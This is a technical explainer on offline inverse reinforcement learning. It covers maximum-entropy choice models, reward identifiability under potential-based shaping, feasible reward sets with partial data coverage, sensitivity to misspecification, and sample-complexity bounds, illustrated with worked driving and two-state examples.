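# Offline inverse reinforcement learning with function approximation in high-dimensional settings

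## Learning a reward from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this function is given, and the task is to find behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In offline IRL, the researcher has only a fixed set of recordings, and cannot ask the demonstrator (the person or system recorded) for more examples or try an action in the environment to see what follows.

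Economists and computer scientists both study how to learn a reward from recorded behaviour, under different names. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives examples from both sides: an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to quantify the risks physicians accept when they pick a treatment, and an engineer who wants to extract a reward from the logs of expert drivers. All three have logs of decisions that don't include the reward.

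Three questions about a log of recorded behaviour are easy to confuse: whether an unlimited amount of data would determine the reward, how much data an estimate of a given accuracy needs, and whether a system trained on the estimated reward behaves better than one trained without it. All three become harder when there are too many situations to list, because the reward must then be a function with adjustable parameters, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. Researchers call this function approximation.

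Suppose a car has recorded a month of its driver's trips. The log holds the car's position and speed, the traffic around it, and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. The analyst wants to find out whether the driver was in a hurry, nervous of lorries or saving fuel.

### States, actions and values

Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states s (the car's position and speed, and the traffic around it), actions a (brake, accelerate, steer), a transition law P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition law, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

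A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expected total when the first action is a and later actions follow the policy.

One more quantity comes up constantly. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

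d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. The sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs equals the policy's expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns many questions about rewards into linear algebra. An analyst can estimate the driver's occupancy measure by counting the pairs in the log, giving less weight to later steps in each trip.

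### The maximum-entropy model

Real drivers do not do the same thing every time they meet the same situation, so a model that expects perfect consistency will fail on the first day's data. The maximum-entropy model allows for this. It assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of the policy. In each state the demonstrator picks the probabilities q(a) that maximise Σ q(a)Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a), and a little calculus gives the answer in closed form. The whole model comes down to three equations, in which PV stands for the average of V over the possible next states:

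Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(PV)(s, a)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Because V and Q now include the entropy bonus, V is a smoothed maximum of Q, which exceeds the largest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Under the third equation, better actions are exponentially more likely and no action has probability zero. How random the demonstrator is depends on the scale of the reward, and multiplying every reward by ten makes the behaviour almost deterministic. Kang proves that for a given bounded reward, transition law and discount factor, the equations have exactly one bounded solution, so these three inputs determine the behaviour uniquely.

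Economists derive the same equations from a different model, called dynamic discrete choice. In this model, the agent always takes the best action, but the value of each action includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard distribution for the largest of many random draws) with the right scale and mean, the two models predict the same behaviour, so an observer cannot use a log of states and actions to tell which model produced it.

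A small invented example illustrates the difficulty of the inverse problem. Our driver approaches an amber light and can brake or drive through. Suppose driving through has an immediate reward of −1, because it is risky, and braking has a reward of 0. Suppose also that being past the junction has value 3, being stopped at the line has value 1, and γ = 0.9. Then Q is 0.9 for braking and −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 for driving through. V is log(exp 0.9 + exp 1.7), about 2.07, and the driver goes through the light 69% of the time.

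Learning a reward means working through the example in reverse, starting from the recorded choices. The driver ran the amber 69% of the time, against 31% for the alternative, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.8, which is the difference between the two Q-values. The choices at this junction don't show that the 0.8 combines −1 of reward with 1.8 of later consequences. Other rewards also fit the whole log equally well, an ambiguity that needs separate treatment. An analyst who assumed that drivers like the actions they take often would wrongly conclude that this driver enjoys running ambers. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, gave the same warning about patients with spinal cord injuries. A patient may pass through an uncomfortable pose to reach a comfortable one, so the frequency of a pose is a poor guide to preference.

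Some work omits the entropy bonus. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) assumes a strictly optimal demonstrator, which the literature calls an expert, and looks for the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

### Copying the driver and explaining the driver

Behaviour cloning is a much simpler way to use the log. It fits a policy directly to the recorded actions by supervised learning, choosing π to maximise the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, as one would train a classifier with states as inputs and actions as labels. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite ALVINN, a driving system from 1988, as an early case. Its designers wanted it to steer as humans do, which is far easier to demonstrate than to write down as a reward.

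Behavioural cloning needs no transition law and no reward. It estimates the probability that a driver would brake in a given situation, but does not show why. Lazzati and colleagues describe this as the difference between behaviour and intent. In their view, a reward can help explain the driver's choices and may remain usable when circumstances change. Li and Burdick (2017), in *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider using a reward to assess operators of surgical robots. A hospital assessing a trainee needs to know how good an action was, which a copied policy usually does not indicate.

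However, a reward determines how to act only in combination with a transition law. Inferring the reward from the log, or deriving a policy from the reward, therefore requires knowing or estimating where actions lead, including actions the driver rarely took.

### What the recordings contain

What can be learned about the reward therefore depends on whose behaviour the dataset records. The most limited dataset contains only expert trajectories. For a deterministic expert, Lazzati and colleagues prove that any reward certain to belong to the feasible set, whatever the unobserved part of the transition law, must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. If a driver always goes through the amber light, for example, the log never shows where braking leads. The analyst therefore can't be certain that a reward scoring braking higher is feasible,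 although in the example above that was the true reward. Lazzati and colleagues observe that IRL in this situation comes close to behaviour cloning and shares its limits.

The remedy is to add transitions from another policy. Other people's trips through the same junction show what happens after braking, even if those people have different aims. Lazzati and colleagues show that once the consequences of the alternative action are known, and differ from those of the expert's action, some rewards that favour the alternative are certain to belong to the set. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses the two kinds of data for different purposes. Its method trains a model of the environment on a separate set of transitions, then uses the expert trajectories to estimate the reward inside that model.

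A third kind of dataset comes from several imperfect demonstrators, such as drivers of mixed ability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robot operators of uneven proficiency and human raters who supply training data for language models. Pooling the data and fitting one reward by maximum likelihood is risky because the fit tends to give high reward to whatever people do often, including common mistakes. Kim and colleagues' method instead requires an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, in addition to the demonstrations. In practice, someone may have to guess this bound. But demonstrators with different weaknesses also visit different states, so one person's data can fill gaps in another's.

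Those gaps are a matter of coverage, which is how well the recorded data include the states and actions that a calculation depends on. The same file can therefore have good coverage for one purpose and poor coverage for another. Zeng and colleagues show that having plenty of transitions at the state-action pairs the expert visits is enough for their likelihood calculation. The feasible set of Lazzati and colleagues depends on the transition law everywhere, so with partial coverage they cannot learn the set and instead bound it from inside and outside.

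An online learner can fill a gap in its data by acting, for example by sending the car to an unfamiliar junction and braking. Offline, a state-action pair that the recorded policies never visit stays missing however long the recording runs, because more trips by the same people along the same roads add precision only where data already exist. The estimated model of the environment is therefore a guess in the empty regions. A policy that enters them reaches states that the training never corrected for, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the errors compound from step to step. They add a penalty wherever the estimated model is uncertain, which keeps the policy near the data but provides no new information about the other regions.

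### Why tables fail, and what replaces them

For small problems, writing the reward as a table works well. Kim and colleagues use a 20 by 20 grid with five actions, so the table has 400 × 5 = 2,000 reward entries, which a standard solver can handle. Methods that store a separate number for each state or state-action pair are called tabular.

Suppose the demonstrator is a writer and each state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. No computer can store a table with an entry for each one. The more serious problem is that almost every text in the data occurs only once, and a separate entry for one text gives no information about any other. The driver's log has the same problem if speed and position are continuous. A usable reward therefore has to generalise from states in the data to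 similar states outside it.

Linear features are the older of the two usual remedies. The analyst chooses a list of measurements φ(s, a), which for driving might include speed above the limit, distance to the car ahead and harshness of braking, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). With three features, there are only three weights to learn, however many states there are. Theorists still favour this form, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the standard assumption. However, if the driver cares about something that is not on the list, no choice of weights can express it.

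A neural network doesn't need the list of features because it builds its own from raw inputs, but using one means losing some guarantees. In the method Li and Burdick published in July 2017, the likelihood of the data is guaranteed to have no misleading local peaks when the fitted function is linear, but not when it is a multi-layer network.

That method was one of several early attempts to move beyond tabular representations. Most earlier algorithms guessed a reward, solved the entire reinforcement learning problem for it, compared the result with the data, adjusted the guess and repeated the process. A few had already found ways to scale up. Li and Burdick mention a linear approximation of the value function from 2000, which needed hand-chosen basis functions, and later methods that compared the recorded trajectories with sampled ones. For rewards that depend only on the state, they proposed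 fitting a single function f(s) = r(s) + γV(s). Given f and the transition law, Q is the average of f over next states, V is the largest Q over actions, and r is f − γV. Any f yields a reward and a value function that agree with each other, so the algorithm never has to solve the full reinforcement learning problem for each guess. With 9,025 states, one training step took 20,942 seconds (nearly six hours) for the tabular maximum-entropy method and 3.3 seconds for theirs with a neural network. The programs ran on different software, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap widened steadily with the number of states.

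Their paper of August 2017 applied the idea to a simulated grid with 10,000 states and 81 actions, and then to recordings of surgical robot operators, with each state a vector of 38 continuous numbers. Both papers needed known dynamics, at least at the states in the data, so their methods were only partly offline by the standard of using recorded data alone. For the surgical robot, the researchers computed transitions from the laws of physics, and for their patients they assumed that each action leads to one definite state. They noted that one could learn the transition model separately, but left that to future work.

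Function approximation does not improve the data's coverage. A network will return a reward for a junction that no one in the data ever crossed, and that reward will look just like one based on thousands of trips.

### Four measures of success

When an author reports that a method "works", the claim can mean at least four different things.

One criterion for success is a small error in the learned reward. Li and Burdick, for example, compute the correlation between the learned reward and the true one. This requires knowing the true reward, which in practice restricts the measure to simulations, and having a rule for choosing among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well.

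Another measure is the expert's suboptimality under the learned reward, which is the best return any policy could achieve under that reward minus the expert's return. Kim and colleagues use this measure on their grid. A value near zero means at least that the expert's behaviour is close to optimal under the learned reward.

Most engineers care about how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs under the true reward, and Zeng and colleagues report this for simulated robots. This measure tests the reward and the training procedure together, so Kim and colleagues avoided a related calculation in their language-model experiment, where an extra stage of policy optimisation could have made the reward itself harder to judge.

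Finally, a learned reward can be judged by performance after the environment changes. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether the policy that is optimal for the learned reward under new transition laws is also optimal for the true reward. The 2026 paper on active IRL measures this by the worst shortfall in performance across a collection of environments.

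A learned reward can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so the expert's suboptimality is exactly zero, but a policy trained on that reward could behave in any way. Li and Burdick saw a milder divergence in their simulations. As the fit to the recorded actions kept improving during training, the correlation with the true reward peaked and then fell, which they attributed to a large network overfitting the recorded trips.

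The amber light example gives a third case, in which the analyst clones the driver's policy and uses its logarithm as the reward. Driving through then scores log 0.69 and braking scores log 0.31. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward satisfies the maximum-entropy equations with a value of zero in every state. It therefore reproduces the driver's behaviour perfectly, and no test of behaviour on the unchanged road could distinguish it from the true reward. If roadworks then leave a queue beyond the junction, getting across is worth only 1, the same as stopping. Under the true reward, Q for driving through drops to −0.1, and the driver goes through 27% of the time. Under the cloned reward, what lies beyond the lights has no value, so the prediction stays at 69%.

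## What unlimited demonstrations can determine

More trips on the unchanged road would not have helped the analyst distinguish the driver's true reward from the cloned one. With an endless recording, she would know the demonstrator's policy π exactly, and also the transition law P if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action in every state. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward would be a problem of identifiability, which more data of the same kind cannot resolve.

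A two-state problem shows most of the difficulty. In state A, action a returns to A and action b leads to B. State B has a single action, which stays in B and has a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The only unknowns are the reward x for taking a in state A and the reward y for taking b there.

### Rewards that make an expert optimal

Suppose first that the demonstrator is a strictly optimal expert who always takes a. Under the usual definition, a reward belongs to the feasible set if, in every state, the expert's action has at least as high a Q-value under the expert's policy as any alternative. Lazzati and colleagues trace this definition to 2021 work by Metelli and others, and their own offline version ignores states that the expert never reaches. In the example, taking a forever earns x + x/2 + x/4 and so on, for a total of 2x, while taking b earns y and then nothing. The expert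 is therefore optimal whenever 2x ≥ y.

Half of all possible pairs satisfy that condition, including x = 1, y = 1.9 and x = 1, y = −50. Under the first pair, the expert gives up a larger immediate reward to keep collecting a smaller one, while under the second it avoids a large penalty for action b.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes useless rewards, such as a constant reward, which fits any demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues mention another, which gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others, and so only restates what the expert did.

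Each condition is a linear inequality, so multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number or adding two feasible rewards gives another feasible reward. The set therefore never shrinks to one reward. To select one, Ng and Russell preferred the reward that separates the expert's policy most sharply from the others, but the demonstrations alone do not support that choice over the other feasible rewards.

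### Rewards that explain varied choices

A demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model might instead take action a 80% of the time. These varied choices are more informative than the expert's constant ones, because the ratio of two actions' probabilities measures how much better one is than the other. But they still leave much about the reward undetermined.

The log-policy reward from the amber light example, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), fits here too. To check it, guess that V is zero in every state and substitute into the equations of the model:

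Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γ · 0 = log π(a | s)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(log π(a | s)) = log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0

The guess satisfies the equations, which have only one bounded solution, so it is correct. The predicted policy is exp(Q − V), which equals π. The same argument holds for any policy that gives every action some probability (full support), whatever the demonstrator was trying to do.

Next, choose any bounded function c of the state and change the reward to

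r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

where the average runs over the next state s′. Guess that V′ = V + c. Then Q′ = r′ + γE[V′(s′)] = Q + c, because the two terms γE[c(s′)] cancel. Adding c(s) to every Q-value in a state raises V(s) by exactly c(s), which confirms the guess. The difference Q − V has not changed, and neither has the policy. This change of reward is potential-based shaping, and c is the potential.

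No reward outside this family fits. If a reward produces π, then log π = Q − V, and substituting Q = r + γE[V(s′)] gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

which is the log-policy reward shaped by the potential V. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for the maximum-entropy model and showed that V can be any function at all. Behaviour in one environment gives no direct information about how good any state is for the demonstrator.

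With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n values remain undetermined. With continuous states, an entire function of the state remains undetermined.

A simulation by Cao and colleagues shows that a close fit to the policy does not guarantee the right reward. They generated a random reward and random transitions for 10 states and five actions, set γ to 0.95, and gave an optimiser the exact policy and transition law. The loss fell almost to zero from six random starting points, and errors in the fitted policy were of the order of 0.0001. The learned rewards were still wrong, and sampling error could not be the cause because the optimiser used no samples.

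In the two-state problem, the potential at B must be 0, since we know B's reward. If the potential at A is also 0, we get the log-policy reward, x = log 0.8 = −0.223 and y = log 0.2 = −1.609. If the potential at A is 2, action a gains 2 − 0.5 · 2 = 1, because it returns to A, and action b gains the full 2. The rewards become 0.777 and 0.391, the Q-values are 1.777 and 0.391, and the model again predicts action a 80% of the time. Both actions have negative rewards in the first case and positive rewards in the second. The choices determine only the combination 2x − y, which is 1.16 for both pairs, so the rewards that fit lie on a line, whereas those that fit the strict expert filled half a plane.

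### Where the fitting rewards agree

The combination 2x − y is the value of always taking a minus the value of always taking b, so this difference is the same for every reward on the line. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves more generally that, for any two policies, all the rewards that explain the behaviour give the same difference in value from any given starting state, as long as the transition law and discount factor do not change.

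This is because the shaping terms cancel along any trajectory. After discounting, shaping adds c(s₀) − γc(s₁) at the first step, γc(s₁) − γ²c(s₂) at the second, and so on. Only c(s₀) remains in the sum, and no policy can change the starting state.

An analyst who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can therefore use log π in place of the true reward. The analyst can even use it to rank another policy above the demonstrator's. Without the entropy bonus, always taking a earns 0.39 more than the 80–20 mixture for every pair on the line.

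If only the ranking of policies matters, the reward can vary slightly more. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers rewards that may also depend on the next state. Two such rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average.

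The two sets of rewards no longer give the same predictions when the environment changes. If the two destinations are swapped, so that a leads to B and b returns to A, V is still zero everywhere under the log-policy reward, and the predicted probability of a stays at 0.80. Under the rewards (0.777, 0.391), b becomes more attractive because it now keeps the demonstrator in A, the state with the higher value. V(A) is about 1.74, so Q is 0.777 for a and 0.391 + 0.87 = 1.26 for b, and the probability of a drops to about 0.38.

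The shaping term causes this because it depends on the old destinations. It added 1 to the reward for action a when a led back to A, and that 1 stays in the reward after a starts leading to B. If the reward also depended on the next state, the shaping term could change when the destinations change. Cao and colleagues recall that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping with this dependence on the next state preserves optimal policies in every environment, for agents without an entropy bonus. A reward written as r(s, a) has already been averaged over next states, so it is tied to the transition law used for the averaging.

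### Adding a condition or ruling rewards out

There is one free number per state, so one extra condition per state, called a normalisation, removes the ambiguity. Economists usually assume that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known. In Rust's model of bus-engine replacement, for example, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost is part of the model's specification.

Kang's proof that an anchor is sufficient takes only a few steps. Suppose the anchor action a₀ has a reward of 0 in every state. Then Q(s, a₀) is just the discounted value of what follows, and the model also requires it to equal V(s) + log π(a₀ | s). Equating the two gives

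V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s)

This is the equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with −log π(a₀ | s) in place of the reward. It has one bounded solution for V, which then determines the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this approach to any condition that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. For example, the analyst might require the rewards to sum to zero, or use a separate record of patient outcomes to set their average under standard medical care.

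The other approach is to restrict the class of rewards, commonly to those that depend on the state alone. In the two-state problem this means x = y, and since 2x − y = 1.16, both must be 1.16.

The table applies these choices to the same recorded behaviour. Every row reproduces the demonstrator's 80% exactly.

| How the analyst picks the reward | x | y | Predicted probability of a after the exchange |
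|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy reward | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.80 |
| Action a has reward 0 | 0 | −1.16 | 0.73 |
| Action b has reward 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Potential of 2 at A | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Reward depends on the state alone | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.20 |

Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalisation and does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true in the original environment, where some reward fits any full-support policy whichever anchor is used. But changing the anchor from a to b moves the prediction after the exchange from 0.73 to 0.48, so the anchor condition must be true if the reward is to be used in another environment. The condition is easier to justify for a bus company, which knows what an engine costs, than for a driver, because it is much harder to say what braking at an amber light is worth to them.

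Demonstrations do not always determine a reward, even one that depends only on the state. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues call two states linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. They prove that a state-only reward is determined, up to an added constant, exactly when a chain of such links connects all the states. Often no state-only reward fits, because a single function of the state has to account for the choice probabilities of every action. Adversarial IRL, a method from 2017, is designed to separate reward from potential using the data. Kang shows that even its ideal solution recovers only log π. Splitting log π into reward and potential then requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions and a sufficiently connected set of states that the data cover. The split is ambiguous if the learned reward may depend on the action.

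### Why a flexible network can make matters worse

Cao and colleagues also study a case closer to function approximation, with a one-dimensional state, linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. The potential must then be quadratic too, which reduces the ambiguity from an arbitrary function to three coefficients, one of which only adds a constant to the reward. A restricted reward class therefore helps by excluding most potentials, but in this case too many remain to determine the reward.

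The same reasoning applies to a reward that is linear in features. The remaining ambiguity consists of the shaping terms c(s) − γE[c(s′)] that some choice of weights can reproduce. A short list of features may reproduce hardly any of these terms. Each added feature can make more of them reproducible, and a large network can approximate very many.

All these rewards give the recorded choices the same likelihood, so which one training finds depends on the initial weights, the optimiser or a penalty on large weights. The larger network fits the recordings better because it can get closer to log π, so an analyst who monitors only the fit will see steady improvement. More trips could reduce the overfitting that Li and Burdick reported, but they would not fix this problem, since Cao and colleagues' optimiser found the wrong rewards even with perfect information.

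A small reward class can be wrong too. If the driver cares about the action and the analyst allows only state-only rewards, the recovered reward may be unique but false. A wrong small class will often fit the demonstrations badly, though, which alerts the analyst to the error. A network flexible enough to represent log π fits every full-support policy, so its fit can't reveal that the reward is wrong.

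### The same reward in different environments

Observing the demonstrator after the consequences of its actions change gives better evidence. Suppose the recordings continue after the two destinations are swapped, and the demonstrator now takes action a 38% of the time. Applying the earlier reasoning to the new arrangement gives a second line, very nearly x = 2y. It crosses the line 2x − y = 1.16 at about (0.78, 0.39), which is the only reward that explains the behavior in both periods.

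Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two environments generally determine the reward up to an additive constant if the environments' transition laws or discount factors differ enough. In each environment the reward must equal log π + V − γE[V(s′)], with that environment's own π, V, γ and transition law. Setting the two expressions equal gives nk linear equations for the 2n unknown values. The method fails if some non-constant potential in the first environment changes the reward exactly as a non-constant potential in the second does. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives this condition from its results on shaping. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also treats three environments, and pairs of experts who share a transition law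 but discount the future differently.

When Cao and colleagues added a second policy that was optimal for the same reward with γ = 0.25 to their simulation, the optimiser consistently recovered the reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before.

Two environments that differ only slightly are much less useful. If the example keeps its original destinations but uses discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49, the two lines are x − 0.5y = k and x − 0.51y = k′, where k and k′ come from the observed probabilities. Subtracting them gives 0.01y = k − k′, so solving for y multiplies any error in k by 100. Estimating the first probability as 0.803 when it is really 0.800 would change y by more than 1. Cao and colleagues make the general point that the equations need to be well conditioned, because estimates of policies and transitions always contain some error.

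A known deadline can replace a second environment. The last choice before the deadline depends only on immediate rewards, while earlier choices also depend on future ones. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations then determine a reward that stays the same over time, up to a constant, if the final payoff is known, every state is reachable in the same number of steps, and the actions differ enough in where they lead.

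An analyst who can choose the environments may need fewer demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that first collects expert demonstrations under each available transition law in turn, until the reward estimate is reliable. It then repeatedly selects the transition law expected to give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the worst shortfall across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

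This requires more than passive data, because every round needs a new demonstration from the expert in the chosen environment. The theory also assumes known linear features and a known degree of randomness in the expert's choices. A robotics laboratory can change the friction of an object and ask the operator to try again, but an analyst with last year's driving log can only look for natural variation, such as roadworks or snow, and has to assume that the driver's goals stayed the same.

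### When people do not follow the model

The maximum-entropy results above all assume that the demonstrator chooses actions as the model prescribes, but Skalse and Abate cite measured differences between human data and data simulated under the standard models. The analyst can't detect this mismatch from demonstrations in a single environment, because a reward of log π fits any full-support policy π. The analyst still obtains a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

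Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the choice model can be before the conclusions fail. In their setup, the demonstrator acts on the true reward by one rule, and the analyst, who has unlimited data, infers the reward by assuming a different rule. They call the analyst's model robust if the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, to rank all policies in the same order.

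The assumption of a strictly optimal expert is not robust to any error. Boltzmann rationality is the most robust of the standard models. In it, action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the ordinary optimal Q-values, without an entropy bonus for later steps. It recovers the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. It also ranks all policies correctly if the assumed level of randomness in the demonstrator's behavior is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. The maximum-entropy model is equally limited for rankings, and Skalse and Abate place it between the other two in overall robustness.

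The maximum-entropy model does less well partly because its agents value having choices. In the two-state problem, an agent can randomise later only if it stays in A, so a patient agent may prefer action a even when always taking action b would earn more reward.

This example also shows that a wrong discount factor can reverse the ranking of two policies. With γ = 0.5, the demonstrator's 80% probability of choosing a implies that always taking a earns 1.16 more than always taking b. An analyst who assumed γ = 0.9 would attribute the preference for a largely to the entropy bonus from staying in A. Under every reward that fits the demonstrations, she would conclude that always taking b earns 0.62 more.

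Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the discount factor or the transition law is wrong, except in trivial environments. They find the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Restricting the reward class usually doesn't help, but it can. For example, if only one transition has any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

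*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a very wide class of choice models, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition law rule out a guarantee of accurate inference. Earlier researchers had expected a nearly correct discount factor or transition law to give nearly correct conclusions, but had left the question open. One possible reason for the sensitivity is shaping. If the analyst's discount factor is off by 0.01, a potential that should cancel leaves behind 1% of its average next value, and the behaviour does not limit how large the potential is.

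These worst-case results don't show that every inference from imperfect data is badly wrong. In the active-learning work, an expert may depart from the model, for example because the assumed randomness is incorrect. The transfer guarantees still hold then, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

Recordings from several environments can also test whether the demonstrator follows the model, which recordings from a single environment can't. With more than two actions per state, two environments usually give more equations than unknowns, so if the demonstrator does not follow the model, often no reward will fit both. The same would happen if the demonstrator's aims had changed between the recordings, and the analyst could not tell from the equations alone which explanation was right.

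## How much data is needed as states and features multiply

Real recordings cover a finite number of trips, so the analyst has to estimate the expert's policy and the transition law from samples. The amount of data this takes is called the sample complexity. For a chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ, a typical proof gives a number of trajectories that guarantees an estimate within ε of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. The proofs below use episodes of a fixed length H instead of a discount factor, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are a better guide to how the data requirement grows than to how many trips to record.

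Most of this theory assumes an optimal expert and tries to estimate the whole feasible reward set.

### A set that recordings can bracket

The 2021 definition of the feasible set required the expert's action to be the best one in every state. That is reasonable when the learner can query the expert in any state, but Lazzati and colleagues point out that offline data doesn't contain the information this requires. If a driver always turns left at the first junction, the log never shows what they would do on the roads to the right, yet the 2021 definition uses those unseen actions to decide which rewards belong in the set.

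Their own definition requires only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible expected total reward from the starting states. They prove that the policy therefore has to be optimal only in the states the expert reaches. A reward may make any behaviour best on the right-hand roads, as long as turning right and then driving optimally earns no more in expectation than following the expert.

The analyst no longer needs to know the expert's policy everywhere, but must still know where turning right leads. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the new set is also unlearnable when coverage is partial, because many transition laws agree on the recorded state-action pairs but differ elsewhere.

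So Lazzati and colleagues estimate two other sets. A reward belongs to the sub-feasible set if the expert is optimal under every transition law that agrees with the data, and to the super-feasible set if the expert is optimal under at least one such law. The true feasible set lies between the two, and they prove that these are its largest learnable subset and smallest learnable superset.

To illustrate this with the amber light, suppose an episode has two steps without discounting, the driver always goes through, and the log contains only this driver's trips. The analyst then doesn't know whether braking leads to the stop line or past the junction. Each candidate reward in the table gives 3 for being past the junction and 1 for being stopped at the line.

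| Reward for driving through | Reward for braking | Driver's total | Total if braking leads to the line | Total if braking leads past the junction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | In both sets |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Only in the superset |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | In neither set |

The middle row is the true reward from the original example. Adding trips by people who brake to the data would put it in both sets. When the data cover every state-action pair, the subset, the superset and the true feasible set coincide.

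### IRLO and PIRLO

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating these sets. The simpler one is IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data). It takes one dataset from a deterministic expert and another from a behavioural policy, which must sometimes take the expert's actions but can take others as well. The algorithm has four steps:

1. List every state in the expert's data, at each time step, with the action the expert took there.
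2. List every state-action pair in the behavioural data and count where each one led.
3. Turn the counts into estimated transition probabilities.
4. Substitute these estimates into the definitions of the two sets.

Both sets can contain infinitely many rewards, so they can't be listed in full. Instead, the analyst submits a candidate reward, and a procedure checks whether it belongs. The procedure computes the highest and lowest value each action could have under the transition probabilities consistent with the data. Its running time grows with HS²A, which is only 500,000 for H = 10 steps, S = 100 states and A = 5 actions.

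To measure accuracy, Lazzati and colleagues first define a distance between two rewards. At each step, it adds the average difference over the pairs the behavioural policy visits to the largest difference over the pairs it never visits. The total is then scaled by the size of the larger reward. The distance between two sets is the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any reward in either set lies from the other set. For an error of at most ε, IRLO needs a number of behavioural trajectories of the order of

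H³Z ln(1/δ) (S_max + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

plus enough to see every pair that the behavioural policy can visit. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that this policy visits, and S_max is the largest number of states it visits at any one step. With full coverage Z equals SAH, so the requirement grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the horizon. Doubling the number of states or halving ε takes about four times as much data.

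The bound for the expert's dataset does not depend on ε. A deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state, so one observation is enough to learn that action, and the dataset only has to include every state the expert reaches. If the rarest of these appears in one trip out of 1,000, about 3,000 trips give a 95% chance of seeing it, which is manageable for a small tabular problem. But when states are continuous, each exact state usually has probability zero, and the bound becomes infinite.

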